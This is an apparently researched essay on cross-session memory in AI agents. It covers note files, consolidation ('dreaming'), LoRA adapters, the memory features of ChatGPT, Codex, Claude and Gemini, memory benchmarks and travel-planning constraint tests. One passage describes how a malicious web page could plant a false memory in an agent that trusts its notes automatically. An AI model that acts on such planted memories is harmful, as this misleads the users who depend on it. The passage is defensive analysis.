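An agent with permission to edit files can decide what to keep. It writes notes while it works, usually as plain text, and in a later session it reads an index or summary and opens whichever files look useful. A person can also read and correct these files, which is much harder with a list of embeddings.

The agent tends to write each note with only the current job in mind. As a result, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Dreams*, a store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. Luo and colleagues cite research in which letting memory grow without restriction made agents perform worse, because errors in the store spread to later work.

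Even a correct note can mislead in a new situation. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that saved a strategy of searching through data recursively, with a procedure that calls itself. The strategy works on small problems but can use up the computer's memory on large ones. A simple success rate would not reveal this, and it would also rank a note that worked the only time it was used above one that worked 97 times out of 100.

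Xu and colleagues treat a note's usefulness as an uncertain probability, represented by a Beta distribution with two parameters, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable evidence. With no evidence, both equal 1. The expected usefulness is α/(α + β), so if the system simply counted results, one success in one attempt would give 2/3, or 67 percent, and 97 successes in 100 attempts would give 98/102, or 96 percent. Instead, it estimates α and β from both the note and the current task, so the recursive strategy can score highly for a small problem and poorly for a large one.

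### Consolidation between sessions

Several companies now run a separate process that tidies up an agent's memory while the agent is idle. In Anthropic's version for developers, which it calls dreaming, a model receives an existing memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value, looks for patterns across the transcripts, and then writes a new store. The process typically takes a few minutes to a few hours. It never modifies the original store, so the developer can attach the new one to future sessions or discard it.

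The main advantage over ordinary notes is the patterns found across sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents arrive at separately, and preferences shared across a team. If six travellers each complain once about a short connection, in six separate sessions with the travel assistant, no single session contains enough evidence to suggest a general rule.

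Consolidation can also destroy information. A model that merges "no 40-minute connections in Frankfurt with a checked bag" with five similar complaints may write "avoid short connections" and lose the exceptions. Anthropic keeps the original store, so such losses can be recovered, but only if someone notices them. Developers can guide consolidation broadly, for instance by telling it to focus on coding style, but Anthropic warns that an instruction to change one particular sentence usually has no effect. Because consolidation isn't immediate, a correction made in the morning may not reach an afternoon session unless the agent wrote an ordinary note of it.

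### Changing the weights

The remaining method is to change the model's weights. A developer turns what happened in earlier sessions into training examples and trains the model on them until it is more likely to give the right answers. The agent doesn't have to search for the memory afterwards, because the new weights affect everything the model writes.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for this, which adds a small trained correction to the original weights without changing them. Suppose W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The model uses W + BA in its place, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, but training has to set only 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. A company could therefore keep a separate adapter for each customer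 without copying the whole model.

The classic problem with this approach is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and the network lost much of the first skill while learning the second. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that improves one can damage another. Facts in the weights are also hard to inspect or delete because they aren't stored as text.

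Training also doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has stored. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as who composed a piece of music. The models could name the piece when given the composer, but usually failed to name the composer when given the piece. When the fact was in the prompt, they could do both. The models were weak by today's standards, but the experiment shows that a fact can be less useful in the weights than in a note.

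Xu and colleagues combine notes with changes to weights. Their system trains a LoRA adapter to predict which notes will help with a task, and leaves the model that does the task frozen.

### What ChatGPT, Codex, Claude and Gemini do

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three generations of memory in ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories and added to it only during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a first version of dreaming, a background process that draws on the user's whole chat history without waiting for an explicit request. That version was never good enough to work alone, so the saved list remained alongside it. In 2026 OpenAI launched a more capable version as a foundation for all users, after cutting the computing power needed to serve free accounts to about a fifth of what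 it had been.

The new version of ChatGPT's memory is supposed to update what it remembers as time passes, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In OpenAI's example of the older problem, a user who has returned to California asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and tell it which topics to raise.

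Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its memories as files on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that the feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, to avoid summarising unfinished work, then extracts preferences, project conventions and known pitfalls in the background. *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), an independent guide, lists the files, which include a short summary that the harness inserts into prompts, a longer registry that Codex can search, a summary of each past conversation, and a folder of reusable procedures. These files correspond fairly well to the division between facts, events and procedures. An optional feature described in OpenAI's *Chronicle* builds further memories from screen captures and stores the memories as unencrypted text that the user can edit or delete.

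Claude's chat product combines notes with search. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, so if the user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take account of it. An older version, which some business customers still have, rewrites one summary every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, and each project has a separate memory. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the topics are short files that users can edit, and Claude Cowork, a product for longer tasks, uses the same files.

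Because Claude's notes are kept separately from conversations, deleting a chat in the current version does not delete the memories Claude formed from it, and the user has to remove those individually. Claude also leaves health, religion and other sensitive subjects out of its memories unless the user opts in. By default, then, it may fail to recall someone's gluten allergy a week later, and a tester who didn't know about this privacy setting could conclude that Claude lacks the ability to remember it.

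Gemini relies more on searching the user's existing data. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how to enter facts by hand, but Personal Intelligence, which Google introduced in January 2026, is more ambitious. If the user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches Gmail for the booking, looks for past reservations to learn what the user likes, and selects what to put in its context. Venkatachary calls this selection "context packing". Because the information stays in the original apps, Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something to delete every chat that mentions it and also disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini could find the information again. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that in November 2026 Google began giving US subscribers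 a summary of what Gemini remembers, which they can correct.

Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may take heavy metal tickets bought for a brother as evidence of the buyer's own taste, or recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned after a day. It may also suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said "I don't usually eat steak." In the steak example, the user supplied the information and Gemini failed to act on it, so by the definition above it did not remember.

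According to the companies' accounts, these products carry information from one session to the next as text and other data that the model reads again. None of the companies describes changing a model's weights to remember an individual user.

### Whether notes count

Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept most of this as memory. They call it a "capability contortion" when an AI system uses a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another, which makes it look more general than it is. Their first example is using huge context windows in place of long-term storage. They argue that this is inefficient, takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

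Their second example is retrieval, which they think hides two separate weaknesses: models cannot reliably recall what they learned in training, and they lack a lasting store of private experience that updates over time. They concede that retrieval can work on private documents, but regard fetching facts from a database as no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning needs.

The argument about scale is strong against replaying the history but weaker against consolidated notes, because the agent reads a short summary and opens other files only when necessary. The argument about integration is harder to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues would apparently accept a LoRA adapter, which is also a separate component that engineers attach to a model, so they can't reject notes merely for being an add-on. The relevant difference must be that an adapter influences every answer automatically,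 whereas the agent has to find and read a note.

People use notes too, and the best-known defence of counting notes as memory is Clark and Chalmers's story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

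"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it and trusts it automatically. The paper also suggests, less confidently, that he must have consciously accepted each entry at some point. Deployed agents meet these conditions only in part. OpenAI tells Codex users to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instructions file rather than depend on memories alone. Automatic trust is also dangerous for an agent that browses the web, since a malicious page could plant a false memory. This is presumably why Codex has a setting that stops it from forming memories from conversations that used web search.

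Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Otto's thinking can depend on a notebook without the notebook being part of his thinking. This matters less for a criterion of general intelligence than for the question of what a mind is, because the criterion could apply to the whole system. A more serious limitation is that the notebook contains addresses, while Otto learned to read, walk and find his way around a city long before he became ill. The story makes a good case that notes can serve as memory for facts, but it gives little reason to think that they can replace learning a skill gradually.

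That suggests an experiment with two agents built on the same model, both given the same itineraries with a travel manager's corrections. One agent keeps and consolidates the best notes it can while its weights stay frozen. The other updates an adapter and keeps no notes. After 50, 500 and 5,000 corrections, the tester should test both on trips that do not closely resemble any single earlier one. Some corrections should follow easily stated rules, and others should reflect judgement the manager can't fully explain, such as which travellers will put up with which inconveniences. The tester should also check whether the second agent has become worse at anything else.

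If the agent with notes keeps pace on both kinds of correction at every stage, then Reece is right that notes and learning are almost indistinguishable. If it stops improving once its experience no longer fits into a summary, or if it learns the rules but not the judgement, then Hendrycks and colleagues are right that notes disguise a missing ability. I expect the judgement cases to be harder for notes, but the adapter might fail them too.

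Thompson holds that notes only simulate learning. If that is a claim about what the word "learning" means, nothing the agent does is evidence against it.

### The case of H.M.

A different question is whether general intelligence requires any kind of memory across sessions. The most famous evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of each of his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events.

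Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but that he scored 67 on a standard memory scale. The average on both tests is 100. He could hold a conversation and solve problems. He once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by working out a scheme of sums to reconstruct it, but a minute or so later he had forgotten both the number and the scheme.

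If H.M. was generally intelligent and had no memory across sessions, then such memory is not necessary for general intelligence. Both premises are open to challenge. An IQ test takes an hour or two and requires little lasting memory, so a normal score shows only that the abilities it measures can survive without such memory. H.M. never lived independently. His work at a rehabilitation centre included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and he could not describe the job when he was away from it. He would not meet a definition of general intelligence based on economically valuable work, and he would score below 100 percent on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

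The other premise, that H.M. had no memory across sessions, is not quite true either, because he could still learn skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved steadily over three days, though each day he did not remember having done it before. A language-model agent with notes is roughly the opposite, since it can recover facts and events from its files but does not get better at anything it cannot put into words. H.M. is good evidence that a person can reason well without forming new memories of facts and events, but his case is not evidence about a mind with no lasting memory at all.

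Defenders of the memory criterion also reply that H.M. had 27 years of normal memory before his operation. He had learned to speak, read and reason, and the operation left most of that intact. They argue that a mature mind can keep using what it has learned after losing the ability to store new information, but that it could not have developed without that ability.

People who lost memory early in life provide a partial test. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with damage to the hippocampus from birth or childhood. They could not reliably remember the events of the day, but they had attended ordinary schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were low average to average. Memory for events is evidently not needed to develop a fairly normal intellect. But all three had learned many facts, so their cases are consistent with a narrower form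 of the reply, that a person needs some kind of lasting memory to become intelligent.

This narrower claim doesn't rule out today's language models. Training changes their weights enormously before anyone uses them, and it could be the equivalent of H.M.'s first 27 years. A frozen model lacks what H.M. lacked afterwards. When Milner examined him in April 1955, H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. Claude made the same sort of mistake when it advised Thompson in August on the basis of January's memory prices. Both errors came from outdated knowledge, not faulty reasoning, and such errors become more frequent and more serious the longer a mind goes without updating. A person or a model in that condition might pass any one-hour test of general intelligence and still be unable to do a job that lasts a year.

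## How memory across sessions is tested

Suppose the travel assistant books the engineer on a route that needs no transit visa. It may have remembered which passport she holds, or that route may just have been the cheapest. To tell which, the tester must establish that the information came from an earlier session, that the agent could not have guessed it, and that the agent used it when the task required it.

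Testers usually check for guessing by asking the questions without giving the model the history. When Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *LongMemEval-V2*, with questions about how to get work done on particular websites, the best model answered only 14.1 percent correctly. A high score means little without this check because, as *DolphinBench* (2026) points out, every system will pass a question that needs no memory, whether or not its memory works. Testers can also give the model only the sessions that contain the answer. If it still fails, the problem is its reasoning, not its memory.

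It is harder to test whether an agent uses what it remembers at the right moment. A direct question such as "Which passport does the engineer hold?" identifies the fact to retrieve. When the request is for the cheapest flight to Montreal, the agent has to recognize without prompting that the passport is relevant. Most memory tests consist of direct questions.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most published scores come from two tests from 2024. LoCoMo, by Adyasha Maharana and colleagues, uses long-running chats between two invented people, each played by a language-model agent. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) explains that each agent has a persona and a timeline of connected events, and that human annotators check the conversations for consistency. The version now in use has 10 conversations, with an average of 27 sessions and 16,600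 tokens each, according to *AMA* (2026). Researchers usually score answers to 1,540 questions, of which 841 need a single fact, 282 combine several, 321 concern dates and times, and 96 also draw on general knowledge.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, used conversations between a user and an assistant instead. Their 500 questions cover five abilities:

- Information extraction: recalling a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned.
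- Multi-session reasoning: combining details from several sessions.
- Knowledge updates: noticing that something about the user has changed.
- Temporal reasoning: working out when things happened, from what the user said and from the dates of the sessions.
- Abstention: recognising that the history does not contain the answer.

One LongMemEval question asks how many weeks have passed since the user met her aunt and was given a crystal chandelier. To write such a question, the researchers start with an attribute of an invented user, such as her belongings. A language model writes a paragraph about her life and proposes questions. People then rewrite the questions and break each answer down into the statements that support it. In this example, the statements are that she met her aunt on a certain day and received a chandelier.

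Next, a model plays the user in a conversation with an assistant and reveals the fact indirectly. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with car insurance and mentions in passing that they have bought a car. The user with the chandelier might ask how to clean crystal. People edit this session, give it a date and hide it among unrelated ones. The system under test receives the sessions one at a time, in order, and then the dated question. If the session is dated 4 March and the question 1 April, the answer is four weeks. Another model compares the system's reply with the reference answer.

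The short version of LongMemEval has about 115,000 tokens of history per question, and the long version has about 1.5 million.

Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, through their ordinary websites. In August 2024, people typed short histories of three to six sessions into each assistant and then asked 97 questions in new sessions. ChatGPT answered 58 percent correctly with GPT-4o and 71 percent with the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored 92 percent when it could read the whole history directly, so most of the failures came from the memory software. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information, while Coze often failed to record things the user had mentioned indirectly.

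### EvolMem

*EvolMem* (Shen, Pei and colleagues, January 2026) tests a wider range of abilities, using 1,600 conversations that average about seven sessions each. Five abilities concern information that a person could state: retrieving facts, keeping a summary up to date, remembering which source said what, drawing inferences from contradictory clues, and reproducing a procedure. The other two are learning a rule from repeated experience and "habituation", which means continuing to follow a user's established pattern without a reminder.

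In one habituation item, the user repeatedly asks the model to rewrite statements in a different style, then later sends a statement with no instruction. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote it, as the test required, but DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to its content. DeepSeek's response may not have been a failure of memory, since a person who sends a statement might well want a reply.

Habituation accounts for a quarter of the total score. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67.5 percent, and GPT-5.1 scored 52.8 percent. But GPT-5.1 had the higher average on the five explicit abilities and did better at learning rules. Gemini's lead came entirely from habituation, on which it scored 84 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 15 percent.

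Shen and colleagues also attached four specialised memory systems to DeepSeek-V3.2. All four scored between 33.1 and 48.7 percent, below the 52.2 percent the model scored without them. The conversations average only about 30 turns, so a memory system has little to add and may leave something out.

EvolMem also provides some evidence on whether memory is a statistical indicator of general intelligence. The models' rankings on it correlated at 0.75 with their rankings on a coding test and 0.71 with those on a mathematics test, but only 0.18 with those on a knowledge test. This pattern is roughly consistent with memory being such an indicator, but Shen and colleagues tested only seven models, so a change in one or two positions could alter the correlations considerably.

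### Current scores

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a simple search of the raw history with 12 memory systems on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. They also ran seven of the systems on two harder tests, MEME and MemoryAgentBench. In MEME, facts change, and a change to one can affect others. MemoryAgentBench combines 14 sources of questions on recall, learning from examples, understanding long texts and resolving conflicts. The table gives high recent scores, excluding companies' tests of their own products.

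| Test | What it mainly covers | High score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Chats between two people | 93.7% | Search of raw history, GPT-4.1 mini |
| LongMemEval | Chats with an assistant | 87.5% | Search of raw history, GPT-4.1 mini |
| LongMemEval-V2 | Experience of using websites | 72.5% | Coding agent searching files |
| EvolMem | Seven kinds of memory | 67.5% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| MEME | Facts that change | 63.2% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the whole history |
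| MemoryAgentBench | Recall, learning and conflicts | 53.4% | Search of raw history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

The best systems have reached the ceiling on LoCoMo. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists the original 2024 results as 32.1 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 87.9 percent for humans. Part of the rise since then comes from a change in scoring, because the original paper scored answers by the words they shared with the reference answer, while most later work has a model judge whether they are right. An independent audit cited in *DolphinBench* found that 99 of the 1,540 reference answers (6.4 percent) were wrong, so a system that answered every question correctly could expect to score about 93.6 percent, almost exactly the current best score.

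Scores on LongMemEval are near the ceiling for simple recall. The search method used by Bao and colleagues scored 98 to 100 percent when the answer came from a single session, 78 percent when it combined several sessions, and 81 percent on questions about time.

The lower scores are weaker evidence about the limits of current AI, since none of them comes from a flagship model of late 2026. On MEME, replacing GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score for reading the whole history from 29.3 to 63.2 percent, and a stronger model would probably raise it further.

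### When facts change

An outdated fact can match a question as well as its replacement does, as with the traveller who moved from Lisbon to Porto. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often this misleads a search. It took 892 real facts that had changed, such as a cyclist's team, from the database Wikidata and tested systems on 468 of them. An ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53 percent of the questions.

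Sorting the top two search results by date put the current fact first for 92.5 percent of questions, but the old fact usually stayed on the list. One of the two models that Murshed used to answer the questions did worse with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the results below it. When the results showed no dates, the choice of method changed accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other. A test that checks only whether the search finds the right fact can therefore rank memory systems in the wrong order.

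Outdated memory can be worse than no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran a sequence of 160 tasks 50 times. In each task, the agent chose a tool for a certain kind of job and found out whether it worked. Past successes were a reliable guide at first, but in the third of four 40-task phases, a hidden rule reversed which tools worked. In that phase, an agent that kept every record active succeeded on 21.0 percent of tasks, compared with 30.9 percent for an agent without memory.

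Their remedy is to withdraw records that new evidence contradicts. Each record has a key that identifies what it is about, a count s of the times later evidence supported it, and a count f of the times evidence contradicted it. The system estimates how likely the record is to be still valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system moves a record to an archive if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, a record with ten confirmations would survive until its 25th contradiction, so the system also archives any record whose recent success rate falls below 34 percent. With this added rule, the agent succeeded on 95.0 percent of tasks during the reversal, and its errors were concentrated in the first few tasks after the change. When Zhou and colleagues removed the archiving step, success fell to 21.1 percent.

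A simpler rule, which overwrites the old record with the latest one, also scored 21.0 percent. In this experiment the rule saved only successes, and an agent that kept choosing the old tool never had a new success to save.

To isolate the effect of memory, Zhou and colleagues ran these trials with fixed programs instead of a language model. The programs did whatever the active records indicated, whereas a capable model might notice that a tool kept failing and try another. The researchers did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions from MemoryAgentBench. When a single fact had changed, the remedy and simple overwriting both scored 89.0 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for keeping everything. On the longest histories, the remedy scored zero and keeping everything scored 35 percent. The remedy also depends on recognising which records concern the same thing. When 20 percent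 of the keys used to match records were wrong, success during the reversal fell from 95.0 to 77.7 percent.

*When Memory Lies* (2026) reports a similar effect with a language model making the decisions. GPT-4o had to move through a space with deadly hazards. It succeeded in 14.4 percent of attempts when it used an outdated memory of the layout without checking it, and in 28.8 percent when it had no memory. Checking each entry before use removed most of the harm.

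When a fact changes, a memory system may also need to remove conclusions it drew from the old fact. Suppose the engineer gets a new passport and the travel assistant updates its record, but it keeps a note, based on the old passport, to avoid connections in the United States. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested such outdated conclusions. Accuracy was 90.7 percent when only the source fact was corrected and 99.6 percent when the outdated conclusion was also removed. Deleting old facts can be risky, however, because an update may turn out to be a mistake. In an experiment in *MoM* (2026), a user withdrew an update without repeating the original fact. The system always recovered the original if it had kept the earlier version, and never did if it had deleted it.

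The hardest MEME questions concern changes with knock-on effects. Every memory system that Bao and colleagues tested scored below 10 percent on these questions, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82 percent correctly when given the relevant evidence in chronological order. The model could mostly work out the consequences, but the memory systems did not supply the necessary information.

### Searching the logs

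If memory systems lose information when they extract facts and write summaries, an agent might do better by keeping its raw logs and searching them. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, written for the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) claims that an agent that queries its own event log matches or beats specialised systems on all major memory benchmarks. Hatchery has a commercial interest in this claim, but academic researchers have tested much the same idea.

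Bao and colleagues use a fixed search, with no agent deciding what to look for. Their method cuts the raw history into short passages, finds the 128 most similar to the question, and uses a second model to choose the best 15. It came first among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons, although its lead was sometimes small, as little as 0.13 points. Adding a step that extracted individual facts reduced its score on MemoryAgentBench from 48.3 to 28.7 percent. They also examined Mem0, a widely used memory product that can update and delete what it has stored. Disabling those two operations raised its LoCoMo score from 67.4 to 69.4 percent.

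Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, let an agent choose its own search terms, look at the results and search again. It averaged 58.2 percent on six sets of questions, compared with 53.2 percent for the best specialised system, though the other systems' scores came from an earlier paper. On LongMemEval it scored 93.2 percent with the short histories and 89.3 percent with longer ones, but these scores come from only 50 and 15 questions respectively.

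The agent's search tool showed the messages around each match, could limit a search to certain dates, and skipped sessions the agent had already seen. With a bare keyword search, the score on the 50 questions fell to 78.7 percent, below the scores of several specialised systems. So keeping raw logs worked well in this experiment, but only with a carefully designed search tool, which is also part of the harness.

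LongMemEval-V2 has far longer histories, of about 25 or 115 million tokens. Codex scored 69.3 percent by searching stored files, while the strongest conventional retrieval system scored 48.5 percent. Adding instructions and helper scripts raised Codex's score to 72.5 percent. Codex took about three minutes per question, which would be acceptable for planning a conference trip but too slow for ordinary conversation.

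Search by an agent can also use more tokens than reading the whole conversation. In *LMEB* (2026), it used about 80,000 tokens for a LoCoMo question that needed one fact and 209,000 for one that needed several, roughly 5 and 13 times the length of an average LoCoMo conversation.

Kumar's claim therefore has good support for questions about details in past conversations, provided that the search is good, but less support for memory in general. Summaries are likely to lose the details that these tests cover. They should be most useful for revealing patterns across many sessions, but the tests contain few questions about such patterns.

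### Problems with the tests

Many of the histories are short enough to fit in one context window. LoCoMo's original 50 conversations averaged only about 9,200 tokens, according to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), and even the longer ones now in use fill less than 2 percent of a million-token window. The short version of LongMemEval also fits easily. A model that reads the whole history can answer without memory across sessions, so these tests measure how well a system finds information in a long text. Only the long version of LongMemEval and tests such as LongMemEval-V2 have histories too long to read at once.

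Using a model to grade answers adds another uncertainty. Borro and colleagues, who tested their own memory product on LoCoMo, told the grading model to be "generous" and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". They took these instructions from Mem0's 2025 paper. *DolphinBench* cites a check in which one grading set-up accepted about 63 percent of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic.

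Other checks are more reassuring. Wu and colleagues found that LongMemEval's grader agreed with human experts more than 97 percent of the time. In *EvalMem* (2026), agreement was 96.7 percent, and the ranking of seven systems on LoCoMo stayed the same when the grading model was changed. *A-TMA* (2026) found 93 percent agreement on whether an answer was acceptable, but only 80 percent when graders could also give partial credit. These findings are compatible with the 63 percent figure, because systems built to answer correctly probably produce few of the misleading answers used in that check. A model grader can usually rank systems that it grades under the same instructions, but comparing scores from papers with different instructions is much riskier.

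Errors in the answer key mostly limit how high a score can go. Three experts who checked the grading for *LazyMem* (2026) also found 19 LoCoMo questions with wrong reference answers, but the top two methods stayed the same after the experts corrected the grader's mistakes. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found a more basic problem with LoCoMo's 446 questions about things that nobody mentioned. Of these, 444 have an empty reference answer, so a widely distributed scoring script cannot grade them. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves these questions out because they reward a system for saying that it has no information, which a system that had lost all its memories could do perfectly. The usual LoCoMo score therefore doesn't measure whether a system admits what it does not know.

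Scores that companies report for their own products warrant particular caution. Borro and colleagues list Mem0 at 62 percent on LoCoMo, and Bao and colleagues list it at 64 to 67 percent. *Beyond Recall* cites a score of 91.6 percent that Mem0 reported for its production system. A better algorithm could explain much of the difference, but *ATANT v1.1* notes that several practitioners could not reproduce published LoCoMo scores with Mem0's open-source version.

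The most serious weakness is that answering a question about the past differs from using the past. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tested whether models respected constraints implied by earlier conversation when a new request did not mention them. As the conversations grew longer, recall of individual facts stayed steady, but performance on implied constraints fell sharply. A system could therefore recall the engineer's passport when asked about it and still book her through a country where she needs a visa.

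Some questions have the opposite fault of requiring reasoning as well as memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites a LoCoMo question whose reference answer is "Yes, since she collects classic children's books". A system might remember the collection and still fail to infer the answer.

### What a score means for a deployed product

A high score on LoCoMo or LongMemEval shows that a particular model, with a particular memory system, can usually find a fact from past conversations when asked for it. It is much weaker evidence that a product will use an old fact unprompted when it is relevant to a new request, or stop using the fact once it is no longer true.

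It also matters whether a test used the product itself. The August 2024 results for ChatGPT came from the product, but OpenAI has since replaced its memory system, so they don't apply to the current version. Most later scores come from research systems with different models, search settings and instructions. These scores also don't reflect product decisions, such as Claude's default of leaving sensitive subjects out of its memories.

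A company choosing a travel assistant would learn more from a small test of its own. It could have the engineer mention her passport while discussing something else, then ask for the cheapest flight to Montreal several sessions later. She could then tell the assistant about her new passport and ask again. The company should repeat the test many times with memory on and off, because an assistant with no memory will sometimes avoid the visa by luck.

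## Handling many constraints over many steps

Remembering the engineer's passport is of little use unless the travel assistant can make a plan that accounts for it along with the budget, the Monday deadline and five other people's flights. Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem, defined by variables, the possible values of each, and conditions the values must meet together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any condition.

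In the travel assistant's problem, each traveller's flight is a variable and the flights on sale are its possible values. The visa rule limits one traveller's choices, but all six travellers share the budget, so the assistant cannot choose each flight separately.

### A trip with one solution

Hendrycks and colleagues use a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik as a sample planning task. The task is small enough that one can prove it has only one solution.

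The stays of 4, 5 and 7 days add up to 16, two more than the length of the trip. Since a day of travel counts for both cities, each flight adds one day to the total, so the traveller must take exactly two flights and visit each city once.

Three cities can come in six orders. The missing flight between Bucharest and Reykjavik rules out four of them, and a meeting with a friend in Bucharest late in the trip rules out starting there. The remaining order, with Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14, fills the trip exactly, so no dates can shift and this is the only solution. Six orders are easy to check by hand, but ten cities have 3,628,800, so a person or program has to rule out large groups of them at once, as the missing flight did here.

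### Four abilities that share a name

People use "constraint handling" for at least four abilities. One is solving a puzzle, like the trip above, where the solver has all the information and only has to reason.

Planning actions under constraints is less well defined. The travel assistant has to find out which flights exist, and each booking reduces the money left for the rest of the trip. It may also have to notice requirements that nobody stated, such as needing a hotel every night.

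Following many instructions in one answer usually involves less searching. If a traveller asks for a three-sentence summary that gives the total price and omits the hotel's name, almost any competent writer can see how to do it. The difficulty is keeping track of every instruction while writing a good summary.

An agent may have to follow the same rules throughout a long interaction. For example, a company might forbid business-class tickets, and the agent has to follow that rule when a traveller asks for one politely, asks again an hour later, and then describes an unusual case. Each decision may be easy, but the agent has to get all of them right.

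### Why more conditions mean more failures

Suppose an agent meets each of n conditions with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all of them is pⁿ. An agent that is 98 percent reliable on each condition will meet all 20 conditions about 67 percent of the time, and all 60 about 30 percent of the time. To meet all 20 conditions 90 percent of the time, it needs to be about 99.5 percent reliable on each.

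*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect in travel planning. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and gives agents tools to search nearly four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Each plan must follow eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant and staying at each hotel for its minimum number of nights, and meet the traveller's own requirements, such as a budget or a type of food.

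When given all the necessary information, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6 percent of the individual commonsense rules, but only 15.2 percent of its plans met all eight. If it had met each rule independently at the same 80.6 percent rate, about 18 percent of its plans would have met all eight. The close match is partly luck, because the rates varied widely between rules. The model never repeated an attraction but followed the minimum-stay rule only about a third of the time. Multiplying the eight separate rates gives 8 to 14 percent, depending on the difficulty of the request. The actual rate was slightly higher, which suggests that failures tended to occur together in the same plans.

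Only 4.4 percent of plans also met all of the traveller's requirements. When the agent had to search for the information as well, its success rate fell to 0.6 percent. It had particular trouble with budgets and often stopped searching too early. On seven-day trips it recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches, compared with 4 in the reference plans.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate how reliable an agent is in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that one violation can spread and grow through a workflow, as when a wrong arrival date leads to a wrong hotel booking. But an agent can also check its work. If it catches and repairs half of its failures, its reliability on each condition rises from 98 to 99 percent, and its chance of meeting all 20 rises from 67 to 82 percent.

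### Trips and logic puzzles

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,600 problems about planning a trip through several cities, 1,000 about meeting friends around a city and 1,000 about finding a time in several people's calendars. Each prompt includes all the flight, travel or calendar information the model needs, so it doesn't have to search. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best on the trip problems, solving 34.8 percent. All five models scored below 5 percent on trips with ten cities.

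Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to find and correct errors in their plans, and scores fell. In one example, Gemini flagged as an error that a plan used the same day for visiting Helsinki and flying to Barcelona, which the test requires. The original prompt had five worked examples from which a model could learn this convention, but the checking prompt left them out. The fall in scores may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the models' limited ability to correct themselves.

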